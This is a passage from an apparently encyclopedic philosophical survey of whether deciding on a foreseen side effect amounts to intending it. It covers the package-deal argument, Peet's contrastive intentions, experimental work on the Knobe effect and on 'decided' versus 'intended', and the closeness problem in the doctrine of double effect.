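Harman argues in *Change in View* (1986) that a rational agent can leave side effects out of its decision and simply believe that they will happen. As Rozeboom presents the argument, Harman starts with a simple case in which someone decides on an end and a straightforward way of achieving it. He thinks all decisions should stay as close to this simple case as they can, because our minds have limited resources. We can keep track of side effects in our beliefs whether or not we decide to bring them about, so including them in our decisions would be wasted effort. On this view, Strategic Bomber decides to weaken Enemy by bombing the plant, and he knows that the children will die but doesn't include their deaths in his decision.

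Rozeboom grants that a belief about all the bad effects would protect Strategic Bomber from Divide and Ignore, and with less effort than a decision to bear them. But he argues that saving effort isn't all that matters in a decision. If a decision is supposed to settle what to do, leaving out the bad effects saves effort only by making the decision worse.

How much effort Harman's proposal saves depends on what deciding to bring something about requires. Including the children's deaths in his decision would take Strategic Bomber a lot of effort if he then had to work out how to kill them and check that they died. But if he only had to be willing to go ahead although they will die, it would take hardly any effort, since he already believes that they will. So the argument from economy is persuasive mainly to those who already think that deciding on an effect carries all the demands of intending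 it.

Goetz's objection, from a 1995 article, rests on his "reason-choice" principle. It holds that a decision includes only those features of an action that the agent took to count in its favor, because only these can explain why the agent decided on it. Strategic Bomber decided on the raid because it would damage Enemy's war effort and in spite of the children's deaths, so on Goetz's principle the deaths are no part of what he decided. Goetz especially needs this result because he also defends a principle that *Contrastive Intentions* describes as very close to decision-to-intention. If the deaths were part of the decision, he would have to say that Strategic Bomber intends them.

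Rozeboom answers Goetz much as he answers Harman. He argues that a decision concludes an episode of deliberation, so it must respond to everything the agent took into account, not only to the reasons that explain it. Goetz would deny this, so the strength of the reply depends on the argument about becoming settled.

Goetz's principle also excludes only unwelcome side effects, so, as Rozeboom notes, it allows a decision to include side effects that the agent sees as counting in the action's favor. A Strategic Bomber who hates Enemy might see the deaths that way, even though destroying the plant would be reason enough for the raid. If the deaths then become part of his decision, and he intends what he decides, he intends them. But he would do nothing to bring the children back if Enemy evacuated the school. Goetz could answer that the deaths do not explain the bomber's decision, since he would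 have made it without them. Goetz would then have to say that a decision includes only the considerations that moved the agent, not everything the agent saw as counting in the action's favor.

### Practical and theoretical conclusions

To leave the deaths out of Strategic Bomber's decision, Harman has to separate what the pilot concludes about what to do from what he concludes about what will happen. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, doubts that we can separate the two without already assuming which effects are side effects. She adapts Anscombe's example of the man at the pump into a case with two gardeners. They make the same movements, and both know that they are poisoning the people in the house, a gang of evil politicians. Murderous Gardener wants them dead so that another group can take power, while Indifferent Gardener only wants his pay.

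On a natural account, the gardeners reasoned differently. Murderous Gardener saw pumping as a way to fill the cistern, filling the cistern as a way to poison the politicians, and poisoning them as a way to change the government. Indifferent Gardener saw pumping as a way to fill the cistern, which was his job, and doing his job as a way to get paid. On this account, he concluded separately, by theoretical reasoning about causes and effects, that he would also poison the politicians.

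Paul asks what makes this the right account of Indifferent Gardener's reasoning. She suspects that it seems right only because doing one's job is *in general* a way to get paid and poisoning one's employers is not. But the gardener is deciding whether to pump this particular water into this particular cistern, not deliberating about jobs in general, and he has known about the poison from the start. His reasoning about what will happen if he pumps is theoretical in a sense, but its result gives him a practical reason not to pump. If somebody asked why he was poisoning the politicians, he could truthfully say that he had to fill the cistern to earn his pay and that this was the only water available.

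Paul does not conclude that Indifferent Gardener intends to poison anyone. She sees an important unity in accepting everything one expects to bring about, but thinks we also need the category of side effects. In her view an intention is a practical commitment, and Indifferent Gardener is not committed to the poisoning, since he would make no extra effort to poison the politicians if they switched to bottled water. So her argument about reasoning supports holistic decision but not the conclusion of the package-deal argument.

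*Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects* (van Miltenburg 2012) replies that Indifferent Gardener's knowledge of the poison plays no part in producing his action. He would have filled the cistern even if he had not known about the poison, whereas Murderous Gardener would not have. Van Miltenburg adds that Paul relies on a conception of practical reasoning that Anscombe rejects. For Anscombe, practical reasoning is working out the means to an end with a view to acting. Poisoning is not a means to anything Indifferent Gardener wants, and he is indifferent in that he does not treat the poison as a reason to stop.

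This may be right about a gardener who doesn't care, but Strategic Bomber does care. He treated the deaths as a serious reason against the raid, and his deliberation involved more than working out means from ends. Van Miltenburg's test still separates Strategic Bomber from Terror Bomber, since Strategic Bomber would have bombed the plant even if he had never heard of the school. This confirms that the deaths are not among his means, but he still weighed them in deciding whether to go.

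Rozeboom notes that Goetz can also answer Paul by distinguishing what the agent counted in favor of an action from everything else the agent considered, without first sorting the reasoning into practical and theoretical parts. This meets Paul's demand for a principled line. But people who agree about where the line falls can still disagree about whether a decision includes only what lies on one side of it. Rozeboom thinks it includes more, because an agent who leaves an action's drawbacks out of the decision is not fully settled.

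### Whether believing in the costs is enough

Rozeboom's case of late discovery does show that believing an action will have a bad effect is not enough by itself, since someone who learns of the effect after deciding has not yet weighed it. However, a defender of Harman can say that Strategic Bomber has more than a belief. He has compared the whole outcome with the alternatives, judged the raid worth carrying out despite its bad effects, and decided on that basis to bomb the plant. If he had learned about the school only after takeoff, he would have had to think again. But if he reaffirmed his decision after doing so, it is hard to see what else he would have to decide in order to be settled.

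The trouble may lie in how the father thinks about leaving his child, though he seems to need something more. He treats it as something that is going to happen, like rain, when it will happen only because of what he has chosen. This evasion may also affect what he does. A father who admits that he is leaving his child at school will phone the school or ask a neighbor to go, while one who only predicts that he won't turn up may do neither. Strategic Bomber would make the same mistake if he told himself that the children were just going to die tonight. To correct it, he has to acknowledge that they will die because he has chosen to bomb the plant, and that he could still turn back. He then has a more honest belief about their deaths, and does not seem to need a second decision as well.

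Rozeboom could reply that acknowledging all this and flying on is deciding to accept the children's deaths. He describes the relevant attitude as a willingness "akin to consent", which a person can have without being practically committed to bringing the bad effect about. If that is all it takes to decide on an effect, then holistic decision is very plausible, but it adds little to what a careful follower of Harman could accept. To say that Strategic Bomber decides to kill the children would mean only that he decides to bomb the plant and is willing to kill them in doing so.

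A holistic belief can therefore take the place of a holistic decision, provided that the agent has weighed the whole outcome, admits that the costs depend on the choice, and chooses with this in mind. Harman and Rozeboom could still disagree about whether to call this a decision *about* the costs. This disagreement would be partly verbal, but it matters to the package-deal argument because both holistic decision and decision-to-intention use the word "decide". Rozeboom's argument supports holistic decision if deciding on an effect means accepting it willingly. Decision-to-intention is most plausible if deciding to do something means becoming set on doing it, as when a man decides to visit his brother and starts looking up trains.

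In a passage that Paul quotes, Castañeda says that deliberate toleration "is of the same family as the acceptance we call intending". The two attitudes do have something in common, since Strategic Bomber cannot honestly disown the deaths he has accepted. But a man set on visiting his brother will look for another train if his own is canceled. Strategic Bomber has only accepted the deaths, and he would be relieved to hear that the school was empty. The package-deal argument requires him to be set on killing the children, and neither the danger of Divide and Ignore nor the need to be settled gives us a reason to think he is.

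## Whether one can decide on an effect without intending it

Even if Strategic Bomber's decision includes the children's deaths, the package-deal argument needs a further premise to show that he intends them. This premise, decision-to-intention, is that a rational agent intends whatever it decides to do. It is hard to reject, because people deliberate to settle what to do, and an intention seems to be the state of having settled it.

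In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet compares intention with belief to defend the premise that deciding to do something involves intending to do it. Someone who wonders whether a rumor is true, and concludes that it is, already believes it. Likewise, someone who wonders whether to change jobs, and decides to, seems to have the intention already. It is hard to make sense of asking her to decide to change jobs without intending to. Peet thinks that deciding and intending go together even in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who intends tonight to drink a mildly harmful toxin tomorrow, whether or not they go on to drink it. The offer gives people a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. But whatever counts in favor of intending to drink it also counts in favor of deciding to.

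Harman, who keeps the decision-to-intention premise, thought that without it we would find it "extremely difficult to see what the connection could be" between what people conclude they should do and what they intend. Drawing on this remark, Rozeboom argues that anyone who rejects the premise must explain why an agent's intention always overlaps with the agent's decision, and why the intention normally covers less than the decision.

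### Personal policies

As Rozeboom presents him, Bratman explains how an agent can decide on an effect without intending it by distinguishing what decisions and intentions do. A decision ends deliberation, while an intention guides what the agent thinks and does afterwards. An agent chooses a whole scenario, including its side effects, and may then intend all of it. But if she has a standing personal policy that conflicts with intending some part of it, the policy keeps that part out of her intention.

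Suppose Strategic Bomber has a policy against killing children. If he intended to kill the children in the school, he would be disposed to look for ways to kill them and to reject options that would save them. His policy disposes him to do the opposite. As long as he keeps this policy, he can choose the scenario in which the plant is destroyed and the children die, but intend only the plant's destruction.

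Rozeboom asks about agents who have no such policy. Suppose a callous pilot flies the same mission, has noticed the school, and has no scruples about killing children. Bratman's account gives no reason to deny that he intends their deaths. Yet he has no more interest than Strategic Bomber in finding out when the school is full, and he would still fly the mission if Enemy evacuated it. Harmless side effects raise the same difficulty, since few runners have a policy about wearing down their sneakers.

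Bratman could answer that it takes less effort to intend only what the plan needs. Rozeboom suspects the opposite may be true, because an agent who has the whole scenario in view must work to pick out the part to intend. He also thinks it isn't enough to show that agents *sometimes* leave side effects out of their intentions, because the commonsense view is that any rational agent can normally do so, whatever its personal policies.

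Rozeboom's other objection is that nothing Bratman has said prevents an agent with a belief about the whole scenario from deciding on one part of it and intending another, since that belief is enough to avoid Divide and Ignore. She might intend to take a job for its pay but decide only on the pleasant walk to the office. This would be bizarre, and an account of decision and intention should rule it out.

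Peet doubts that policies can keep people from intending an effect, even people who have such policies. Policies allow exceptions. Someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt can leave it off in special circumstances and still have the policy. Strategic Bomber might likewise regard the raid as an exception, in which case his policy wouldn't stop him from intending the deaths. And if he has a policy against killing children but knowingly chooses to kill some, it is not clear that he avoids inconsistency merely by not intending their deaths.

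If the policy forbids *killing* children, Strategic Bomber breaks it when he drops his bombs, whatever he intends. If it forbids only *setting out to kill* them, he can keep it and still bomb the plant, and the policy explains why he won't intend their deaths. But he can have this second kind of policy only if he already distinguishes setting out to kill people from knowingly killing them. Bratman's three marks of intention explain that distinction independently, and they apply equally well to the callous pilot, so it may be better to rely on the marks and drop the policies.

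### Intending an option before choosing it

Rozeboom looks for the source of intentions earlier, in deliberation. In his example, a woman considers whether to ask her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She can't weigh this option without thinking of it as serving some end, because many of the reasons for an action come from the end it serves.

Rozeboom then argues that for the option of asking to have seeing the parade as its end, the employee must be provisionally committed to asking for the sake of the parade. He takes this commitment to be a conditional intention to ask for the day off in order to see the parade, provided that she decides to ask. Believing that asking will promote the end is not enough. She may also believe that her request will distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, but that is not why she is thinking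 of asking. She may even *want* to distract the supervisor and still regard this as a happy side effect.

Once she decides to ask, she knows that the condition holds, and her conditional intention becomes an ordinary one. Her decision comes from the same conception of the option, but because it concludes her deliberation, it must also cover the costs that made her hesitate, such as annoying the supervisor. Rozeboom thus meets both of his demands, since her intention and her decision both include asking for the day off in order to see the parade, but only the decision includes the annoyance.

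Strategic Bomber likewise begins by considering whether to bomb the plant in order to weaken Enemy. When he thinks of the school, he weighs the children's deaths, and if he goes ahead, his decision includes them. But he does not intend them, because he never considered killing the children as a way to weaken Enemy. Terror Bomber did consider this, so if he decides to bomb, he intends to kill them.

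But Rozeboom needs to explain why Strategic Bomber's conditional intention doesn't expand when he learns about the school, since he thinks that conditional intentions do expand to include some of the means that agents discover while deliberating. He gives two reasons why they leave out side effects. First, a conditional intention does not conclude anything, so it need not respond to everything the agent has considered. Second, including side effects would take effort. If Strategic Bomber intended the deaths, even conditionally, he would have to watch for evidence that killing the children required further steps. He need not do this if he merely believes that they will die and is willing to go ahead.

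To support the claim that people conditionally intend the options they are weighing, Rozeboom adds a deadline to the story. The woman must ask in person by five o'clock, it is now three, and the trip takes two hours. Unless she intends to set out now, she ought to stop deliberating. Rozeboom thinks this is because the woman already has a conditional intention to ask, which requires her to intend the means. A simpler explanation is that she intends to keep the option open while she thinks, and can do so only by leaving now. It is also odd to say that people conditionally intend everything they consider. A man tempted to betray a friend for money, and seriously weighing it, might protest that he doesn't intend to betray anyone yet, on any condition.

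Peet raises two other objections. First, he finds it hard to accept that intentions are not the conclusions of practical reasoning. The idea that they are was the main attraction of decision-to-intention. Rozeboom allows that intentions are conclusions in the sense that deliberation produces them, but says that only a decision has the function of settling the matter. Second, Peet doubts that intending side effects takes more effort than accepting them if intending them makes few new demands on the agent. On Bratman's view, intentions do make such demands, so this objection works only if some intentions are exceptions, as Peet goes on to argue.

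Even someone who rejects conditional intentions can accept much of Rozeboom's explanation. People normally consider an action as a way of achieving something, and a drawback they notice while deliberating doesn't change what they would be trying to achieve. This explains how a decision can respond to more than the agent intends.

### Killing the family rather than stopping

Peet prefers to keep both premises of the package-deal argument and deny that its conclusion follows. In his example, Ben keeps pumping gas into a house for money and does not seem to intend to kill the family inside. But Peet says it doesn't seem obviously false that Ben intended to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*. It does seem false that he intended to kill them *rather than let them live*, since he would do nothing to stop them if they left the house.

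Peet suggests that we take these sentences at face value. Intending would then relate an agent to both an action and an alternative, so Ben could intend to kill the family relative to one alternative but not another. Preferences already have this structure. It makes little sense to say that someone prefers tea without some idea of what she prefers it to, and she may prefer tea to coffee but not to water. Peet compares only the structure, because an intention, unlike a preference, also commits the agent to acting. Another comparison comes from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. You may be able to tell that a man on television is George Bush and not Janet Jackson, but not whether he is George Bush or the comedian Will Ferrell impersonating him. You have then partly answered the question of who he is, just as Ben has partly answered the question of whether to kill the family.

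An *all-out* intention to do something, in Peet's terms, is an intention to do it rather than not do it. When we say without qualification that someone intends to do something, we usually mean an all-out intention. Ben has an all-out intention to pump the gas but a *merely contrastive* intention to kill the family.

According to the package-deal argument, Ben has considered the deaths and kept pumping, so he has decided to kill the family. But his decision is to kill them rather than stop pumping. A rational agent's intentions match its decisions, so he intends to kill them rather than stop pumping. Peet accepts this much but rejects the further step to an all-out intention to kill the family, because the argument doesn't show that Ben has made an all-out decision to kill them.

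The proposal also covers the ambidextrous player who tries to hit two targets while knowing that he can't hit both. All-out intentions to hit each would be inconsistent, but he can consistently intend to hit target 1 rather than neither and to hit target 2 rather than neither. Peet argues that these don't add up to an intention to hit both. If I intend to go to the gym rather than the party, and to the library rather than the party, you may well infer that I intend to go to both. But that inference fails when the two actions are alternative ways of reaching one end, as they are in the video games. Peet's example is a man who goes out in his best suit on a wet and windy day with an umbrella and an ugly coat. He intends to use the umbrella rather than get wet, and to wear the coat rather than get wet, but he doesn't intend to do both, since he will only need the coat if the wind makes the umbrella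 useless.

A drawback is that a merely contrastive intention lacks most of the features by which we recognize intentions, since Ben's attitude to the deaths does not have Bratman's three marks. Peet replies that Ben's intention still gives him a practical problem, which is how to keep himself going rather than how to kill the family. Most people would find it very hard to go on pumping gas into an occupied house, so Ben might grit his teeth, look away, or think about what he will do with the money.

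Peet changes the case to meet the natural objection that Ben's *belief* that the family will die would be enough to give him this problem. In the new version, Ben expects the family to smell the gas and escape, but resolves to keep pumping if they don't. He no longer believes they will die, but he still has to prepare himself for the possibility. This shows that the problem doesn't depend on expecting the deaths, but not that Ben needs an intention to kill, even a contrastive one. He could prepare himself just as well if he had an all-out intention to *pump*, whether or not the family stays, and knew what that might involve.

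The proposal has a harder time separating the two bombers. Peet describes an all-out intention as one that ranks an action above every alternative. But Terror Bomber doesn't rank killing the children above every alternative, since he would much prefer that Enemy surrendered with the children alive. If that is enough to make his intention merely contrastive, then his attitude to their deaths is the same as Strategic Bomber's. Peet can reply that agents rank only the realistic or relevant alternatives, or that they first divide the possibilities coarsely and revise their intentions when they notice a new one. On the second answer, if Terror Bomber discovers a bloodless way to win, he gives up his intention to kill the children and forms a new plan. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to give up any of his intentions when he learns that the school is empty. This separates the two men, but it depends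 on which discoveries would force each of them to change his plan, which is Bratman's consistency requirement again.

Peet concedes that someone might reserve the word "intention" for all-out intentions. He thinks this would make little substantive difference, because merely contrastive intentions would then be a newly identified state of mind with its own role in planning. But he admits that decision-to-intention would be strictly false on that usage. His disagreement with Rozeboom would then be quite small. Both hold that Ben has accepted the family's deaths as part of what he chose, but that he is not set on killing them. Rozeboom calls this acceptance willingness, and Peet calls it a partial intention.

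### What people call intentional

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute appeal to what people would naturally say, and since 2003 several have run experiments to test those claims. The best known, reported in Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), is about the word "intentionally". Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story about the chairman of a company. In the version half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and the environment is harmed. In the other version, the program would *help* the environment, and the chairman cares just as little.

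Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result when he gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to his men. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said that he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said that he did not do so intentionally.

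In both stories the agent foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it, so his state of mind does not seem to explain the difference. Knobe suggests that blame explains it. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the agents an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more blame or praise someone gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

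This result, now called the Knobe effect, worries anyone who wants to use intentions to explain moral judgments. If people call a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, they can't use its being intentional as independent evidence that the agent did wrong. One way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that people think the chairman harmed the environment unintentionally but are reluctant to say so because it would sound like an excuse. In that case, the Knobe effect should disappear once they have some other way to condemn him.

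Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported in 2021 that it does disappear. They asked people whether they agreed that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment, *but* that he knowingly harmed it and should be blamed for doing so. People tended to agree. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler point out in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that people may have agreed because of the second half of the sentence, in spite of the first. They add that a sentence of this form can be acceptable when its first half alone would not be, as when someone says that the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal isn't big but huge.

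Sytsma and colleagues therefore asked 67 people to rank four statements, covering every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. Just over half ranked highest the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame. Only 21% ranked highest the statement that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally, although it condemned him just as strongly. In a second study, 250 people rated their agreement with such statements. They again favored the one that called the harm intentional, but the margin was small and was statistically significant only when the researchers combined two groups of participants and used a one-tailed test. The evidence is against explaining the Knobe effect by saying that people call the harm intentional only to convey blame. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, lists replications of the effect with other cases, cultures and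 age groups.

None of this shows that people think the chairman *intended* to harm the environment. Peet cites a 2004 experiment in which Knobe found that, in similar cases, most people called a side effect intentional but avoided saying that the agent intended it. Knobe's indifferent chairman is also a poor test of the package-deal argument, which concerns agents who take a side effect seriously before they act.

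### "Decided" and "intended"

John McGuire wrote a version of the chairman story that is better suited to this question. In *Can one decide to do something without forming an intention to do it?* (2016), he argues that people can decide to bring about some side effects without intending to, and he supports the argument with an experiment using the story. *Deciding Without Intending* (Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) reprints it. In the story, a new program will raise both profits and carbon dioxide emissions. The chairman wants the profits but not the emissions, partly because the company has a good environmental reputation. He considers the matter carefully and then tells the vice-president to go ahead. McGuire asked one group whether the chairman *decided* to increase emissions and another whether he *intended* to. People were more inclined to agree that he had decided to.

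Nolte and colleagues ran five experiments with adults in the United States to test how far this result could be trusted. In each experiment, they asked every participant about both words. The first four experiments used McGuire's story, and the fifth used new stories.

| Experiment | People | How they answered | Decided | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "decided" first | 100 | Agreement from 1 to 7 | 5.87 | 3.63 |
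| 1, "intended" first | 109 | Agreement from 1 to 7 | 5.43 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 104 | Chose the better of two descriptions | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 106 | Selected every description that applied | 57.5% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 105 | Selected the program, the emissions, both or neither | 41.0% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 261 | Yes or no, about one of five stories | 73.2% | 47.5% |

The first experiment confirmed McGuire's result and showed that it did not depend on asking different people about each word. But the story is about someone making a decision, so people may have agreed that the chairman decided to increase emissions when they meant only that he decided to start the program, knowing it would increase them.

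In the second experiment, people could say that by choosing between two descriptions, once for "decided" and once for "intended". In one description, the chairman decided (or intended) to start the program and *knew* that it would cause environmental damage. In the other, he also decided (or intended) to cause the damage. Hardly anyone chose the second description for either word, and 91 of the 104 people rejected it for both. This seems to count against McGuire, but a person who prefers one description may think the other is also true. The researchers had also changed the wording from deciding to increase emissions to deciding to cause "environmental damage", which people may be more reluctant to accuse the chairman of.

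In the third experiment, people could select as many descriptions as they liked, and the gap between the words grew very large. Nearly half selected "decided" without "intended", and only two people did the reverse. But the list did not include deciding to start the program, so some people could still have used "decided to increase emissions" to report that decision.

The fourth experiment removed this problem by asking participants both what the chairman decided to do and what he intended to do, with starting the program and increasing emissions as possible answers to each question. Almost everyone selected the program both times. For the emissions, 41.0% said that he decided to increase them and 21.9% that he intended to, while a majority selected neither. Nolte and colleagues call this result mixed, because the two percentages differed significantly in a direct comparison but not in their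 fuller statistical model. They also note that 24 people selected "decided" without "intended", no more than would be expected if all four combinations were equally likely. That is a strange standard, since nobody thinks people were answering at random. It is more telling that only four people selected "intended" without "decided". Of the 28 people who distinguished the two words, 24 therefore did so in the direction that McGuire predicted.

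The fifth experiment used five different stories. In one, Mike is driving with Maria to a work dinner and wants to take the road with a view of the sunset. Maria warns him that this will make them late. He thinks it over, says that he would take the faster road if they could see the sunset from it, and takes the slower one. Of the people who read this story, 85% said that Mike decided to arrive late and 49% said that he intended to. The difference was in the same direction in all five stories, though in some it was too small to be statistically significant on its own. Being late for dinner is not a serious wrong, so the difference between "decided" and "intended" does not seem to depend on strong moral disapproval.

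Across Nolte and colleagues' five stories, 79 of the 261 people said that the agent decided on the side effect without intending it, and 112 said that he both decided on it and intended it. These results are more modest than their conclusion that people are "overwhelmingly inclined" to attribute decisions without intentions. The second figure is also awkward for almost everyone in the debate, because Bratman, Rozeboom and Peet all start from the judgment that agents like Mike do not intend their side effects. Peet calls that judgment "almost universal", yet nearly half of these people said that the agents did intend them. Perhaps they use "intend" in the broad way that Sidgwick recommended. Or perhaps, because they could only answer yes or no, they said "yes" to mean that Mike was not late by accident. The second suggestion fits the earlier experiments, in which far fewer people attributed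 the intention when they had other descriptions to choose from.

Experiments like these can test claims about words. If "deciding to do something" just meant "forming an intention to do it", it would be puzzling that so many people apply one phrase and withhold the other. That is a good reason not to defend decision-to-intention as a truth about meaning. But the premise concerns what *rational* agents intend, and nobody asked these people whether the chairman was rational. A majority also can't settle whether a willingness to bear a cost is a kind of intention, as Peet thinks, or a different state of mind, as Rozeboom thinks. Knobe himself says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". The experiments don't yet test Peet's proposal either, because none of the five asked whether the chairman intended to increase emissions *rather than cancel the program*.

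The answers do fit the suspicion that the two premises of the package-deal argument use "decide" in different senses. People who say that Mike decided to be late without intending to be presumably mean that he knowingly accepted being late, not that he was set on it, as a sulking guest might be. If "decide" means "knowingly accept", the decision-to-intention premise is false.

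## The closeness problem: when a plan seems not to need the harm

Strategic Bomber can answer the package-deal argument by saying that his plan doesn't need the children to die. The closeness problem arises because people who attack their victims on purpose can often say the same of their victims' deaths. Foot introduced it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) with a story about cave explorers. A fat man leading them out gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they blow him up and then claim his death was merely a foreseen side effect, because they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces", or only to blast him out of the cave. Foot thinks defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say where to draw the line.

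Her story parallels a dispute about surgery in childbirth. In a craniotomy, a surgeon saves a woman in labor by crushing the unborn child's skull. Catholic moralists who relied on double effect condemned this as intentional killing, but many allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, which also kills the child. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the child's death is not strictly a means in the craniotomy either. The change in the size of the head saves the woman, and the operation would have succeeded just as well if the child had somehow lived. Foot grants that the doctrine's usual wording allows Hart's interpretation, but she thinks that interpretation would "make nonsense of it from the beginning".

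Foot gives two reasons for rejecting the excuse. The first is that wanting an event under one description and not under another doesn't make it two events, one aimed at and the other not. This can't be enough by itself, because Strategic Bomber's dropping of his bombs is arguably the same act as his killing of the children, and he knows it, yet he seems to intend the act only as dropping bombs. Her second reason is that even if the crushing and the death are two events, they are "much too close" for the doctrine to separate them. She asks what the criterion of closeness could be but leaves the question aside.

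### The argument from finely described intentions

Bennett shows that the explorers' excuse follows from a reasonable test of intention. Under this test, a man intended an effect if he would have been less likely to act had he believed it would not occur. For the two bombers, the result depends on which of their other beliefs we imagine changing too. If Terror Bomber stops expecting deaths but still expects the raid to lower morale, he will fly anyway. If Strategic Bomber stops expecting deaths and infers that the plant will survive, he will stay at home. Besides the belief that people will die, Bennett therefore changes only the bombers' beliefs about what the deaths would *cause*. Terror Bomber then expects no loss of morale and calls off the raid, while Strategic Bomber still expects to destroy the plant and flies.

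The test gives the usual verdict on the bombers, but not on the surgeon. If he had believed that the child would somehow survive, he would still have expected the operation to save the woman, and he would still have crushed the skull. By this test he doesn't intend the child's death. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A plan needs only some features of the means it uses.
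2. Unless the agent wants a feature for its own sake, he intends it only if his plan needs it.
3. The plan does not need the harm, because it would have worked just as well without it.
4. So, unless he wants the harm for its own sake, the agent does not intend it.

It is easy to accept that the plans in the cave and craniotomy cases don't need the harm. The explorers need the man out of the way, and their plan would work just as well if he survived. But Terror Bomber seems to need the deaths themselves to frighten people. Bennett uses the first premise to argue that he doesn't, by dividing death into two parts. The body stops working, and it never starts again. Terror Bomber needs only the first part, because the bodies have to stay "inoperative" only until the war ends.

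Bennett has an example in which dividing an effect in this way seems correct, though it can look like a trick. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. He is sure that a union broken up for a month will never recover, but he doesn't care what happens to it after the new year. We would naturally say that he intends the month of disunity and merely foresees the rest. Killing a union means ending it for good, and Bennett's principle is that nobody intends a combination of two features without intending each of them. The politician has therefore knowingly killed the union without intending to kill it. Anyone who accepts this description of him needs a reason to describe Terror Bomber differently.

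The argument, if sound, extends to nearly any harmful act. Bennett's arsonist needs a building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays. The argument applies even to Foot's clear examples of intentional killing, in which gravediggers supply people with poisonous cooking oil to create orders for graves, and a judge has an innocent man executed to prevent a riot. The gravediggers need only the orders, and the judge needs only a crowd that believes the man is dead. Hardly any plan requires its victims to stay dead forever. Pain is harder to remove from a plan, because a torturer who wants information needs his victim to suffer, and even brief agony is a harm. The argument would therefore excuse killers more readily than torturers, which is a strange result.

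Harman suggested to Bennett that people's thoughts are often too coarse for these distinctions. If a bomber thinks only of killing people, and it has never occurred to him that they might be inoperative without being dead, we shouldn't say that he intends one and not the other. Bennett accepts this, but replies that the bomber only has to entertain the idea, even as a fantasy, for the distinction to apply to him. An arsonist, for example, might imagine the building reassembling itself after the insurance payout. Under Harman's suggestion, then, a bomber who had never thought of the distinction would count as intending to kill, but one who had thought of it would not.

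The fact that nobody recovers from being blown apart doesn't solve the problem, because if certainty were enough to make an effect intended, Strategic Bomber would intend the children's deaths too. Refusing to divide permanent changes into an earlier and a later part would commit us to saying that the politician intended to destroy the union for good. Bennett concludes that no clear theory of intended means gives only the verdicts we believe. According to Stuchlik's *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), philosophers often think that the problem is especially acute for accounts of intentional action in Anscombe's style. Stuchlik defends such an account and thinks that these philosophers have exaggerated the problem.

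### Killing people to make them look dead

Bennett's bomber says that he intends to make the civilians look dead. In 2006 three philosophers gave much the same answer to him, and FitzPatrick (2006) develops it most fully in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. FitzPatrick argues that the bomber intends to make the civilians look dead by killing them. He drops the bombs to kill people, kills them to make them look dead, and makes them look dead to demoralize Enemy, so he has mistaken an earlier means for a side effect. Delaney adds that the bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but chose killing. Pruss gives the same answer in *Plans and their Accomplishment* before going on to a harder case.

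FitzPatrick is not persuaded that the bomber didn't intend the deaths just because the plan would have worked if, by some miracle, the bombs had only knocked people out. This possibility shows only that the bomber did not want the deaths for their own sake and could conceivably have reached his end in another way. But he had no control over miracles and no knockout bombs. A commuter who drives to work would be just as happy to arrive by magic, but she still intends to drive. To show that he didn't intend the deaths, the bomber has to show that killing people was not the method he actually adopted.

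FitzPatrick concedes that the bomber has a better answer, which is that he makes the civilians look dead by hitting them with the bombs, not by killing them. On this account, the blast tears their bodies apart, which separately kills them and makes them look dead, so their deaths are not a means to the appearance. The answer would be less convincing if he used a gas that left no marks, since his victims would then look dead because their hearts had stopped. But he could use Bennett's distinction and say that he needed their hearts to stop only for a while. FitzPatrick still thinks that this is sophistry, but he admits that it is harder to expose than the bomber's first claim.

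Delaney discusses a case by Mark Johnston that avoids the reply from the start. An evil enemy is hiding in an impregnable fortress. Its leaders can see only video screens that show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets, and they will surrender if they see that this has happened. The attackers detonate the weapons over small civilian targets. The explosions alone produce the images and the surrender, so the deaths contribute nothing. Delaney accepts that he can't treat the deaths as an earlier means here, which leads him to his proposal about complex intentions.

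The reply also fails in the cave and craniotomy cases, where the agents don't even need a clever answer. The explorers kill the man by blowing him up, not the other way round, and the surgeon likewise kills the child by crushing its skull. The explorers clear the passage by setting off dynamite, and they set off the dynamite by lighting a fuse, so the man's death is not one of the steps by which they clear it.

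Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, treat Bennett's bomber, the cave and the craniotomy as parallel. The cases are parallel only once the bomber has given his better answer, because until then we can say that he has misdescribed his own plan. Afterward, all these agents admit that they intend to do something terrible to their victims' bodies and deny only that they intend the harm. FitzPatrick responds by looking for a criterion of closeness, while Warren Quinn revises the doctrine so that it no longer matters whether the agent intends the harm itself.

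### The first mammal in the zoo

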